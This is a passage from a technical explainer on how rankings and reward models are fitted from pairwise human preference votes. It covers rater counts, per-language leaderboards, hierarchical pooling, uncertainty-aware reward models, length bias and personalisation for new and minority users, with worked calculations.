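| Offensiveness | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, first question | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, third question | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

One or two raters per item usually worked best when a model only had to match the majority label, but dozens or hundreds worked best when it had to match the full distribution of labels. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues) likewise found that as many as 100 responses per item could make results more reproducible on a fixed budget. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a summary for Google Research, concludes that the usual one to five raters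 are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten.

That advice is too broad. For the full-distribution measure, Pandita and colleagues got the smallest p-values with many raters but the narrowest confidence intervals with ten or fewer. In one simulation based on the toxicity data, with 2,500 judgments, model A beat model B on this measure in 86% of runs with one rater per item and 87% with 250. Pandita and colleagues did not test their recommendations on newly collected data. The results also depend on the simulation's settings. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), a different way of resampling the judgments raised the budget needed for several measures from 500 to 2,500.

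Many raters per item also can't replace repeated votes from one person. If 100 members of the 70/30 population each judged A against B once on the same prompt, A would still get about 51 votes. Extra raters can show that people agree on some prompts and split on others, but not whether one side cares more.

### Separate rankings by language

If the data record how people differ, an analyst can fit a ranking for each group. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) did this with about 89,000 decisive Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. They divided the votes by language, language family and task, and fitted a Bradley–Terry ranking to each group with at least 50 votes.

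The five leading models moved by 5 to 14 places on average between the global ranking and the rankings for individual language families. Grok-4 was third overall but last of the 52 models in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic, Hausa and Somali. Grouping votes by language produced much wider score gaps than grouping them by task, by hour or at random. Moondra and colleagues conclude that the global ranking averages over groups that each have consistent preferences but conflict with one another.

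Some of these differences are probably real, since models vary in how well they handle each language, and a ranking dominated by English prompts would hide that. But having few votes per group can produce the same pattern. In a group of 50 votes, each of the 52 models appears about twice on average. Without a prior, a model that loses both its votes drops to the bottom and widens the score gaps. In Italian creative writing, voters preferred a Llama 4 model to GPT-4.1 Mini and o3 to an Amazon model. The fit ranked all four, although nobody compared a model from one pair with a model from the other. The comparison with random groups rules out small group size as the explanation only if those groups were equally small.

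The paper's most striking result, that five rankings "covered" 96% of the votes compared with 21% for the global ranking, is also its weakest evidence. A vote counts as covered if at least one of the rankings being tested gives the actual winner at least a set chance of winning. With five rankings, this amounts to choosing the best prediction after seeing the result. Any ranking with wide score gaps, combined with its exact reverse, would cover every vote. Five unrelated random rankings with wide gaps would cover about 97%, because each has an even chance of placing the winner higher. The test also used the same votes that produced the rankings.

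Moondra and colleagues also report that 72% of decisive votes are offset by an opposite vote on the same pair. (In their abstract, they give the figure as nearly two-thirds.) A typical split of 64 to 36 would produce the 72% even if everyone had identical preferences. They also calculate, using base *e*, that a model with a 50-point lead wins 53% of votes. On Arena's base-ten scale, it would win 57%.

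Other researchers have worked around the same shortage of votes. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) divides a dataset of 174,000 votes by ethnic group and keeps only 15 of its 33 models so that each group has enough connected comparisons. The smallest group still has 1,392 votes, or about 13 per pair of models. The analysis adds pseudo-votes to smooth the results.

### Partly pooling groups

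A hierarchical model is a compromise between a single global ranking, which treats all groups as having the same preferences, and separate rankings, which treat one group's votes as uninformative about another's preferences. It gives each group its own adjustments to a shared set of scores, and estimates from the data how strongly to shrink those adjustments towards zero.

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) used this method for HUMAINE, a leaderboard run by the research recruitment company Prolific. To compare 28 models, they recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, balanced across 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns, then picked an overall winner and judged four specific qualities.

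Prolific's *HUMAINE*, an earlier description of the project, gives the equations. The advantage of model *i* over model *j* for a particular person is

$$\eta = (\theta_i-\theta_j)+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt3}\,(\Delta_i-\Delta_j)$$

where θ is a model's shared score and Δ is the sum of its adjustments for the person's age group, ethnic group and political group. Davidson's tie model then converts η into the chances of a win, a tie and a loss. A separate scale τ controls the size of the adjustments on each of the three dimensions. If age groups disagree consistently, τ for age grows and the adjustments keep more of their size. If they don't, it shrinks and pulls the adjustments towards zero. To produce the overall ranking, the program weights the groups by their share of the population in census data.

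The scale τ has an exponential prior with a mean of 1/12, which makes small differences more likely than large ones. At that mean, a typical adjustment is about 15 points on the Elo scale. Each group supplied 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons, or about 130 to 190 per model, so a score fitted to one group alone would have a standard error of 25 to 30 points. If each group were ranked separately, random error would be larger than the expected differences, which is the argument for pooling. But because each group's own data are so noisy, the prior and the other groups' votes strongly influence its result.

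Model rankings varied most by age. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among Americans over 55. Among Britons, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model. Models in the middle of the ranking had similar scores, so shifts of one or two places there may reflect very small differences in preference.

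Partial pooling can only find differences along the dimensions it includes. If the 30% who strongly prefer B were spread evenly across ages, ethnic groups and parties, every adjustment would be close to zero and A would still rank first. The HUMAINE model also adds the three adjustments together, so it can't represent a preference found only among, say, young Republicans. Models that estimate each person's own preferences avoid these limits but need several judgments per person.

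### Guaranteeing large groups a place near the top

Another approach keeps a single list but uses it to offer readers a choice of models. Many readers try the first few models and keep the one they like best, so a good top three should include at least one model that suits each large group. *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, a 2026 conference paper by Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, shows that pairwise votes alone can't ensure this.

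In one example, two populations of users rank six models, *a* to *f*. In the first population, 60% of users rank them from *a* down to *f*, and 40% rank them in the opposite order. The second consists of ten equal groups with varied rankings. Each pair of models gets the same split of votes in both populations, so a Bradley–Terry fit gives the same order for both, with *a*, *b* and *c* on top. These three include every user's favourite in the second population, but in the first they are the three models that 40% of users like least.

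Haghtalab and colleagues propose a requirement called local stability. For every *k* and every model outside the top *k*, at most 1/*k* of users may prefer that model to all of the top *k*. The top three in the first population fail this requirement, because 40% of users prefer *f* to all of them and the limit is 33%. Moving *f* into the top three would fix this.

Their algorithm builds the list in rounds, each time adding models that suit the users whom earlier choices served badly. It requires a number of comparisons from each user roughly proportional to *k*, because it uses information about which preferences belong to the same person. For a chosen set of *k* models, the proof limits the share of users who prefer some outside model to slightly more than 16/*k*. For a full ranking, the limit is about four times as high. Both limits exceed 100% when *k* is 10, so the proof guarantees nothing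 about the top ten.

The algorithm did much better in simulations. Haghtalab and colleagues took 20 leading Arena models and simulated users by adding noise to the models' rankings in 20 prompt categories. With little noise, the Bradley–Terry ranking violated the stability requirement for the top four and top five. With moderate noise it did so only for the top five, and with a lot of noise it never did. The algorithm's rankings met the requirement every time. However, the simulated users always voted consistently, and the differences between them came from prompt categories rather than from real people.

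A site could not apply the method to votes it already has, because the algorithm chooses each user's comparisons based on earlier answers. Readers would also have to interpret the list differently, because in the 60/40 population a model in the top three could be the one that most users like least.

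## What reward models learn from answers compared once

A reward model is trained on far fewer comparisons per answer than a leaderboard has per model. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) report in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that Arena has about 26,000 comparisons per model, while in typical reward-model training each answer is compared only once.

Each answer appears in only one comparison, so fitting a separate score to every answer would put an infinite gap between the two scores in each pair and leave the pairs unconnected to each other. A reward model avoids this by computing each score from an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent the prompt and answer. A vote on one answer then also changes the scores of answers with similar embeddings.

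Sun, Shen and Ton prove that a network trained in this way predicts win rates more accurately as comparisons accumulate, provided that the embedding contains everything that determines the true reward and that the reward varies smoothly with it. For embeddings of realistic size, the guarantee is very weak. The part of their error bound that shrinks with more data is

$$n^{-s/(s+d)}$$

where *n* is the number of comparisons, *d* is the length of the embedding and *s* depends on how smooth and regular the true reward is. With *s* = 2 and an embedding of 2,048 numbers, a thousand times as many comparisons would reduce this term by less than 1%. Real reward models learn much faster than that, presumably because the embeddings already separate good answers from bad ones along a few directions.

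### Features, penalties and stopping times

Suppose an embedding has two features, correctness and length, and the reward model multiplies each by a weight. In the only comparison, the preferred answer was more correct by 1 unit and longer by 2 units, so either feature could explain the vote. A squared penalty on the weights, known as weight decay, makes the weights proportional to these differences, so length gets twice the weight of correctness. Length then accounts for four-fifths of the score gap, because both its weight and its difference are twice as large. The model would score a wrong answer above a correct one that is 2 units shorter. A second vote, for a short correct answer over a long wrong one, could reduce the weight on length to zero.

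The scale of the features thus acts as a prior, which comes from the language model underlying the reward model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) measured this influence by having reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Google's Gemma gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

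Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma, using identical comparisons and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the difference narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed the same. They varied the number of comparisons in a second dataset from 13,000 to 106,000 and concluded that mitigating the difference takes about 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from those built on Llama and Gemma after 100,000 comparisons. Two published reward models, trained with an extra penalty that preserves the language model's original abilities, differed strikingly after more than 630,000.

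These results fit the usual pattern, in which a prior's influence fades as data increase. The larger datasets also involved more training steps, but the 77,000-comparison run levelled off early, which suggests that extra steps alone wouldn't have closed the gap. One-word questions may exaggerate the effect, because even a large dataset of ordinary answers may contain few comparisons that show whether people value love above freedom.

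Early stopping is another implicit prior, since it leaves the weights closer to their starting values. Developers traditionally trained reward models for a single epoch, or one pass through the data, to avoid overfitting. That default has weakened. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models with various settings, and eight of the 18 best used two epochs. The starting model mattered greatly in some subjects. In mathematics, reward models built on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters outperformed others with 70 billion.

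A developer can also use label smoothing, which treats each vote as slightly uncertain. For a score gap *d* in favour of the winner, the loss becomes

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(d)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-d)$$

and is smallest at *d* = ln((1 − ε)/ε). With ε = 0.1, the best gap is 2.2, which predicts a 90% win rate. This prevents infinite gaps, but the limit is the same after one vote as after 1,000 unanimous votes. Label smoothing therefore doesn't express any extra doubt about the single vote.

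### One vote against a thousand

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three options in which that extra doubt is essential. Option 1 has a true reward of 1 and the other two have 0, so voters prefer option 1 to either of them 73% of the time. The dataset contains 1,000 comparisons of option 1 with option 2, but only one of option 1 with option 3.

With probability 0.27, the single vote goes to option 3. Maximum likelihood then gives option 3 an infinitely higher score than option 1, and a language model trained to maximise the score will learn to produce option 3. In the other 73% of cases, option 1 gets the vote and the infinitely higher score. The language model then learns to produce option 1, which is the best option, but the reward model wrongly predicts that option 1 will always beat option 3.

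The risk grows with the number of rarely tested options. If ten poor options were each compared with option 1 once, there would be a 96% chance that at least one would win. Training optimizes for high scores, so one such error can be enough to steer it toward a poor option.

Adding one pseudo-win and one pseudo-loss to the comparison between options 1 and 3 gives option 3 two wins and one loss. Its lead over option 1 falls from infinity to ln 2, or 0.69, but it still ranks first. The table shows this result for a dataset in which option 1 won 731 of its 1,000 votes against option 2, whose score is set to zero. The last row subtracts one standard error from each score, calculated with the pseudo-votes counted as data.

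| Method | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 1.00 | 0 | infinite | Option 3 |
| One pseudo-win and one pseudo-loss | 1.00 | 0 | 1.69 | Option 3 |
| The same, less one standard error | 0.93 | 0 | 0.47 | Option 1 |

Pessimism can reverse the order of options 1 and 3, whereas shrinkage only narrows the gap between them. Option 3's standard error is 1.23 and option 1's is only 0.07, so subtracting more than about 0.6 standard errors from each score puts option 1 first. Adding pseudo-votes between the two options can't reverse the order, because with *k* on each side, option 3 leads by ln((1 + *k*)/*k*), which approaches zero as *k* grows but stays positive.

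A strong enough prior pulling all three options towards a common centre can reverse their order, because the 1,000 votes then count as evidence that option 1 is above average. The reversal requires slightly more than three pseudo-wins and three pseudo-losses per option against an average opponent.

Pessimism can also pick the wrong option. In this example, it selects option 1 whichever way the single vote went, so it would not select option 3 even if that option's true reward were 2. Only more votes could correct the mistake.

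Zhu and colleagues describe an established pessimistic estimate:

$$\hat r_{\text{pess}}(a)=\hat r(a)-\frac{\lambda_a}{\sqrt n}$$

Here *n* is the total number of comparisons, and λ is larger for options that appear in few of them. This method's guarantee holds only if the data compare the best option often enough and all scores stay within a fixed range. The second condition matters because subtracting a finite amount from an infinite score leaves it infinite. Pessimism therefore needs shrinkage or some other limit on the scores. The penalty is also hard to calculate for a neural network.

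### Smoothing the labels during training

Early stopping can pick the right option in this example without estimating uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues show that if all scores start equal, one training step moves each score in proportion to the option's wins minus its losses. That difference is +461 for option 1, −462 for option 2 and +1 for option 3, so option 1 scores highest. But the same rule favours options that people have compared often. An option with 60 wins in 100 comparisons would score higher than one with nine wins in ten.

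Iterative data smoothing, the method Zhu and colleagues propose, lets training continue while weakening the labels of rare comparisons. It has four steps:

1. Give the recorded result of each comparison a label of 1, meaning that it is certain.
2. Adjust the reward model to fit the current labels better, with a step size of α.
3. Replace each label *y* with (1 − β)*y* + β*p*, where *p* is the probability that the adjusted model gives to that result.
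4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

Votes on a pair that appears many times in the data move the scores quickly, so the gap approaches its true value before the labels have changed much. A pair that appears only once barely moves the scores. The model still predicts about 50% for it, so its label drifts from 1 towards one half and the vote loses its effect. This depends on choosing β between the speeds at which rare and common pairs move the scores.

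The method still needs a stopping rule. Zhu and colleagues prove that a simplified version has only one resting point, where every label is one half and every gap is zero. Their accuracy guarantee for common pairs applies before the labels drift far, so running the procedure too long would erase good evidence along with bad.

In a simulation with 60 comparisons and 10 or 20 options, ordinary maximum likelihood and the pessimistic estimate both overfitted, while iterative data smoothing kept improving until it converged. The researchers tested the performance of the resulting choices with only one random seed. They suggest the pessimistic estimate failed because nothing limited the scores.

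They also trained reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters on comparisons from Anthropic's HH dataset. They replaced the human votes with simulated ones from a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores served as the true reward. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two epochs, but with smoothing the error on new comparisons kept falling. When a small language model was trained against the ordinary reward model, its true reward was falling within a few thousand steps, while one trained against the smoothed version kept improving.

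This was a favourable test because the simulated votes followed the Bradley–Terry equation exactly, so their only flaw was random error. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that biased votes may also contribute to overfitting. They also restored the best version of the model after each epoch, which is itself a kind of early stopping.

### Reward models with uncertainty estimates

More recent work tries to measure the uncertainty that pessimistic methods rely on. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes reward models as especially vulnerable when data are limited and training is random, and builds uncertainty into language model training. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes replacing the single score with a probability distribution, from which one can calculate an adjusted reward.

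*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of estimating the uncertainty. One of them, the Bayesian linear head, puts a Gaussian prior on the weights that turn an embedding *z* into a score. Its estimate of the uncertainty is

$$u=\sqrt{z^{\top}H^{-1}z},\qquad H=\sum_{\text{votes}}(z^+-z^-)(z^+-z^-)^{\top}+\lambda I$$

where *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected answers. The uncertainty is large for an answer whose embedding points in a direction along which the compared answers rarely differed. In a direction with no data at all, it depends only on λ, the strength of the prior.

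As printed, the paper's equations add the prior, weighted by λ, to an average over votes in the fit but to a sum over votes in the uncertainty formula. With the main training set of 62,000 comparisons, the prior would be 62,000 times as strong in the fit as in the uncertainty formula.

Two of the other methods train an ensemble, a group of models with different random starting weights, and use the spread of their scores as the uncertainty. A penalty keeps each model close to its own starting weights, so their scores still differ where there are no votes. The fourth method randomly switches off parts of one network and measures how much its scores change.

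None of the four methods was best in every setting. The size of the starting model and its earlier training mattered most. The Bayesian head and one of the ensembles, both of which leave the language model's features unchanged, did much better when the starting model had already been trained as a reward model. Larger models gained less than expected, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. They did not test whether better uncertainty estimates lead to better language models, so the comparison gives little evidence about whether pessimism helps in practice.

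### The same person, three days later

All these methods start from the recorded vote, but the same person may vote differently on another day. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), an October study of chatbots that remember their users, tested this. Participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

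| First judgment | Same side chosen again | Rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60% to 84% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41% to 74% |
| Both | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57% to 77% |

The Wilson intervals treat all judgments as independent. The judgments came from only ten people, so the real uncertainty is greater, and the difference between the first two rows could be due to chance. Participants could also call a pair "about the same", so someone answering at random would have picked the same side again less than half the time.

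If a person picks her usual favourite with probability *p* each time, and ties are ignored, she chooses the same side twice with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². The rates in the table imply a *p* of about 85% for "much better" and 71% for "slightly better". A standard reward model treats both judgments as the same kind of win. The researchers instead dropped the "slightly better" judgments and the ties, which left 291 of their 821 usable comparisons. The remaining labels were cleaner, but none came from close comparisons.

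Inconsistent votes may come from carelessness as well as from weak preferences. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a paid rater as judging some pairs carefully and picking at random on the rest. It cites estimates that more than 20% of the labels in many preference datasets are noisy. Because people can legitimately disagree, there is usually no correct answer to check a rater against, so the paper proposes checking whether a rater's repeated votes on the same pair agree. Low agreement is still ambiguous, because a careful rater who finds two answers equally good will also vote inconsistently.

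### Close, hidden or chosen by default

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, shows that this ambiguity goes deeper than random error. In this model, published in July, the log-odds of choosing answer A over answer B are

$$\ell=\eta+\beta\Delta$$

The reward gap Δ is how much better A would seem after full consideration. Attention β determines how much of that gap affects the choice. The default η covers everything that favours A regardless of quality, such as its position on the screen or a familiar format.

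Suppose A wins 60% of an unlimited number of votes, which gives log-odds of 0.41. All four of these explanations predict exactly the same result:

| Explanation | Reward gap Δ | Attention β | Default η |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is slightly better, and voters notice | 0.41 | 1 | 0 |
| A is much better, but the difference is hard to see | 4.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| The answers are equally good, but A's format is familiar | 0 | any | 0.41 |
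| B is better, but A's format outweighs what voters notice | −1 | 0.5 | 0.91 |

Xing proves that the problem is general. For any set of rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults will reproduce the observed choices exactly. More votes make the 60% estimate more precise, but they don't help to choose between the explanations. A prior can select one, but unlike the priors discussed earlier, its influence doesn't fade as votes accumulate, so no number of votes will correct a wrong selection.

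The second row is the most worrying for safety, because an answer may contain a serious error that few voters notice. A standard reward model would treat the flawed answer as nearly as good as the sound one. Even if the analyst knows β and there is no default, finding out which answer is better takes about 100 times as many votes when voters give the comparison a tenth of the attention.

Uneven attention can also put answers in the wrong order even when most voters choose the better answer in every pair. In one of Xing's examples, A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. A wins 60% of votes against each of B and C, while B wins 88% against C because the difference between those two is easy to see. With equal numbers of votes per pair, the Bradley–Terry scores are 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C. B ranks above A because it beats C by a wider margin than A does.

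No single set of scores can fit these three win rates exactly, so Xing looked for similar inconsistencies in 15,001 decisive Arena votes on 32 models. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations without real cycles. The excess is statistically clear but small, and pooling different people and prompts could produce it even if voters paid full attention.

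A default that voters apply consistently does not worsen the fit of a Bradley–Terry model. If voters always give concise answers the same advantage, the model fits perfectly and includes that advantage in the scores. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the scores reflect considered preferences.

Xing's result applies to passive data, meaning records of choices alone. An experiment that varies how much time or help voters get could reveal which differences they had been missing. Written reasons can also help. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that write a critique before choosing an answer. They found that 20% to 30% of the correct choices came with a flawed critique, because a model with only two options can easily guess right. Rewarding critiques that resembled human ones improved both the critiques and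 the choices.

### Length: too few labels or biased ones

Length is the best-documented surface trait that reward models learn. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tests for it with pairs of answers that differ in one respect, such as a concise answer and the same answer padded with redundant phrases, and compares reward models' choices with people's. It links the models' reliance on surface traits to imbalances in their training data, and concludes that standard training magnifies small imbalances.

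In the earlier style-control example, an answer twice as long as an equally good one won 55% of the time, so each doubling adds 0.2 to the score. A reward model that extends this trend would give an answer 16 times as long an advantage of 0.8, or a 69% win rate. Voters may never have seen such an answer, but training on the score would reward a language model for writing one. The bias comes from the votes, and the lack of comparisons at extreme lengths lets it grow. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight preference for length in the data.

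The two causes need different remedies. In the earlier example with two features, the model relied on length because its only vote could not separate length from correctness, and one well-chosen comparison fixed this. If voters favour long answers, more votes of the same kind will confirm the bias. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) draws on theory in which reliance on surface traits persists even with unlimited data. This may happen because preferred answers are longer on average, or because length correlates with real quality.

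The second of these reasons needs a further condition. If voters cared only about quality, the features captured it fully and the votes followed the Bradley–Terry equation, unlimited data would reduce the weight on length to zero. The model keeps relying on length when one of those assumptions fails, for instance because the network measures quality imperfectly and length helps predict the vote.

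The evidence for biased labels is stronger than the evidence for scarcity. Christian and colleagues found that the starting model's influence shrank as the number of comparisons grew, but they measured a preference for certain values, not for length. A direct test would vary the number of labels while keeping their bias toward length the same.

To counter biased data, Moya and colleagues add artificial ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in a surface trait. Each answer is equally likely to be labelled the winner, so the trait doesn't predict the winner in these pairs. A tie has no effect if the model already scores both answers equally, so they select the ties with the largest score gaps, or those expected to most reduce the model's reliance on the trait. Selecting ties this way worked as well as adding them at random, and required fewer of them. They developed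 the method for direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

Removing the effect of length altogether can also do harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that two existing corrections reduced overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) sets the narrower goal that length alone should never make a reward model prefer a wrong answer. It tests this on mathematics questions by expanding correct answers from an average of 171 words to 477 and comparing their scores with those of incorrect answers averaging 184 words.

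## What a personalised reward model assumes about a new user

A standard reward model gives an answer the same score for every user. If most voters like long answers, a language model trained on that score will write long answers for everyone, including people who want two sentences. A personalised reward model instead uses each user's choices to learn how she would score an answer. A new user creates a cold-start problem, because the model has to score answers for her before she has made any choices. The usual solution, described in *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026), is to assume she has the average preferences of earlier users, then update that assumption by Bayes' rule as she makes choices.

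### The average plus a deviation

Suppose the model scores answers by features such as length, and each user puts her own weight on each feature. The weight has a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation:

$$w_u = \bar w + \delta_u$$

A squared penalty keeps the deviation small until the data support it. If choice *i* suggests a weight of *y*, the model looks for the deviation that minimises

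$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\bar w-\delta_u)^2 + m\,\delta_u^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \hat w_u=\frac{m\bar w+n\bar y}{m+n}$$

where ȳ is the average of the *y* values. The penalty therefore works like *m* extra observations of a perfectly average user.

Suppose the population's weight on long answers is +1, a new user's true weight is −1, and the prior counts as 10 observations. Before she has made any choices, the model estimates her weight as +1. After 5 choices the estimate is (10 − 5)/15, or +0.33, so the model still predicts that she prefers long answers. The estimate reaches zero after 10 choices and turns negative after the eleventh. After 30 choices it is −0.5, half her true weight.

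This simplified linear calculation treats every choice as a direct measurement of the weight she gives to length. A real choice shows only which of two answers she preferred, and the answers usually differ in many ways besides length, so a real model learns less from each choice.

The more people's weights differ, the smaller *m* should be. Developers can estimate it from earlier users by empirical Bayes.

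### Two methods and their results with new users

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, fit each new user without pulling her towards the average. Their network turns a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers φ, the reward features, and a user's score is a weighted sum of them:

$$r_u(x,y)=\phi(x,y)^{\top}w_u$$

The network learns the features from comparisons labelled with who made them. For a new user, the method freezes the features and fits only her weights, by logistic regression on her choices.

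Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, propose a method, Reward Basis Decomposition, that builds in the average explicitly:

$$r_u(x,y)=e(x,y)^{\top}V(\bar w+\delta_u)$$

Here *e* is an embedding from an existing reward model, and *V* reduces it to a few scores that all users share. The method learns *V*, the population weights and the deviations together, with a penalty on the deviations. A new user starts with a deviation of zero, so she gets the population's scores. The method then freezes everything else and learns only her deviation.

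The table shows how accurately each method predicted new users' choices. Barreto and colleagues simulated 500 new users, each of whom liked or disliked 13 properties of an answer, such as its length or its share of adverbs. Eldagla and colleagues used 60 real people from Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from five countries. The two columns come from different tasks, so accuracies are comparable only within a column.

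| Choices by the new user | Reward features, simulated users | Reward Basis Decomposition, real users |
|---|---|---|
| None (shared model) | 62.6% | 66.6% |
| 1 | 54.8% | – |
| 3 | 57.5% | – |
| 5 | 58.9% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 70.5% | 65.5% |
| 25 | – | 66.3% |
| 30 | 76.6% | – |
| 50 | 77.7% | 66.1% |
| 90 | 79.0% | – |

With five or fewer choices from a new user, the reward-features method did worse than a shared model that ignored the user's identity. Many combinations of 13 likes and dislikes can explain so few choices, and the fit does not favour the common combinations. With 10 choices, the method did 8 points better than the shared model.

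Reward Basis Decomposition never improved on its starting point. With five choices it scored 1.2 points lower, which is within the variation between runs, and with 50 choices it still showed no gain. The personal terms also did not improve results for people whose choices the method had trained on, even those with at least 250 comparisons.

Eldagla and colleagues tested whether their method could find personal preferences. When simulated users had strong and conflicting tastes, a user's own weights predicted her choices 40 points better than another user's did. They also planted opposing preferences in the embeddings of PRISM, a dataset from 75 countries, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore find strong preferences but may miss weaker ones.

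It may also miss preferences that the embedding doesn't record. The embeddings came from an ordinary reward model, which gives each response one score for everybody, so its training may not preserve the features people disagree about. Barreto and colleagues' results support this explanation. When they fitted personal weights to features learned without user labels, accuracy after 10 choices was 62.9%, practically the same as the shared model's. The planted preferences can't test this explanation, because the researchers defined them within the embedding.

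The published objective also averages the loss over comparisons, so a fixed penalty grows stronger as data accumulate, as it does on a leaderboard. If the program applies this objective to one new user alone, a prior that counts as 10 observations after 5 choices will count as 1,000 after 500, and the user in the worked example will stay at +0.33 however many choices she makes. This doesn't explain the missing gain, because removing the penalty in the main fit didn't help.

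Earlier evidence for this kind of personalisation was partly the result of a formatting error. Eldagla and colleagues built on LoRe, a method with higher reported accuracies, and found that its published code stored each preferred answer as plain text and each rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore identify the preferred answer by its punctuation. Correcting this lowered accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the existing reward model. LoRe also does not allow negative weights, which makes it harder to represent a user who dislikes what most people like.

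### Users far from the average

Shrinkage towards the population harms users more the further they are from the average. In the linear calculation, a user's remaining error is m/(m + n) times her distance from the average. After 5 choices, the user at −1 has an error of 1.33, while one at +0.8 has an error of 0.13.

Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, measure this disadvantage by grouping users by their preferences rather than by demographics such as age or ethnicity. They define a user's support rate as the share of other users who would make the same choice as her, averaged over her comparisons. In their first dataset, Personal-LLM, the minority is the 15% of users with the lowest support rates. In the second, DSP, each user prefers one of five writing styles. The majority prefers an academic or a business style, and the minority is split among the other three, each preferred by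 5% of users.

Three personalised models were tested. VPL summarises a user's past choices in a hidden variable, GPO predicts a user's preferences from examples of them, and P-RLHF learns an embedding for each user.

| Accuracy | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| VPL | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
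| GPO | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| P-RLHF, minority votes weighted up | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |
| Trained further on the minority only | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |

The personalised models were 9 to 55 percentage points less accurate for the minority than for the majority. Several of the minority scores are well below 50%, which is worse than random guessing. A model that is wrong two-thirds of the time for minority users has learned the majority's preference and is applying it to them.

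PAFO, the correction that Zhao and colleagues propose, has three steps:

1. Train a personalised model on everyone, then train copies of it further on each minority group to make specialists.
2. For every comparison in the training data, record the win probability given by the specialist for that user's group. The original model serves as the majority's specialist.
3. Train a single model to match these probabilities as well as the recorded choices.

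The final model needs no group label, which matters because a company rarely knows which group a user belongs to. PAFO builds on P-RLHF and improved on its minority accuracy by about 5 points on both datasets. Majority accuracy also rose, by 1.8 points on Personal-LLM and 0.3 on DSP. The specialists, a cruder correction, were the most accurate for the minority but lowered majority accuracy by 15 and 29 points.

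PAFO's advantage over giving minority votes more weight is less certain. The Personal-LLM minority is 15 users with 20 test comparisons each, so the gap between 73.3% and 75.0% is five comparisons out of 300. Zhao and colleagues also simulated all their users, whose tastes probably differ more sharply than real people's. Every user had already supplied 20 choices, so the results show that minority users can remain badly served after the cold start, but not how well PAFO would work for a new user.

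### Changing the starting point

A developer could start the new user at the average of a group instead of the whole population, or keep the population average and give it less influence. Suppose her group has an average weight of −0.5, with three-quarters of its members at −1 and a quarter at +1. The table applies the linear formula to her and to a member of the same group who likes long answers. In the last column, that second user has made only one choice so far, and picked a short answer by mistake.

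| Prior | Dislikes long answers, 5 choices | Likes long answers, 5 choices | Likes long answers, one slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population (+1), counts as 10 | +0.33 | +1.00 | +0.82 |
| Group (−0.5), counts as 10 | −0.67 | 0.00 | −0.55 |
| Population (+1), counts as 1 | −0.67 | +1.00 | 0.00 |

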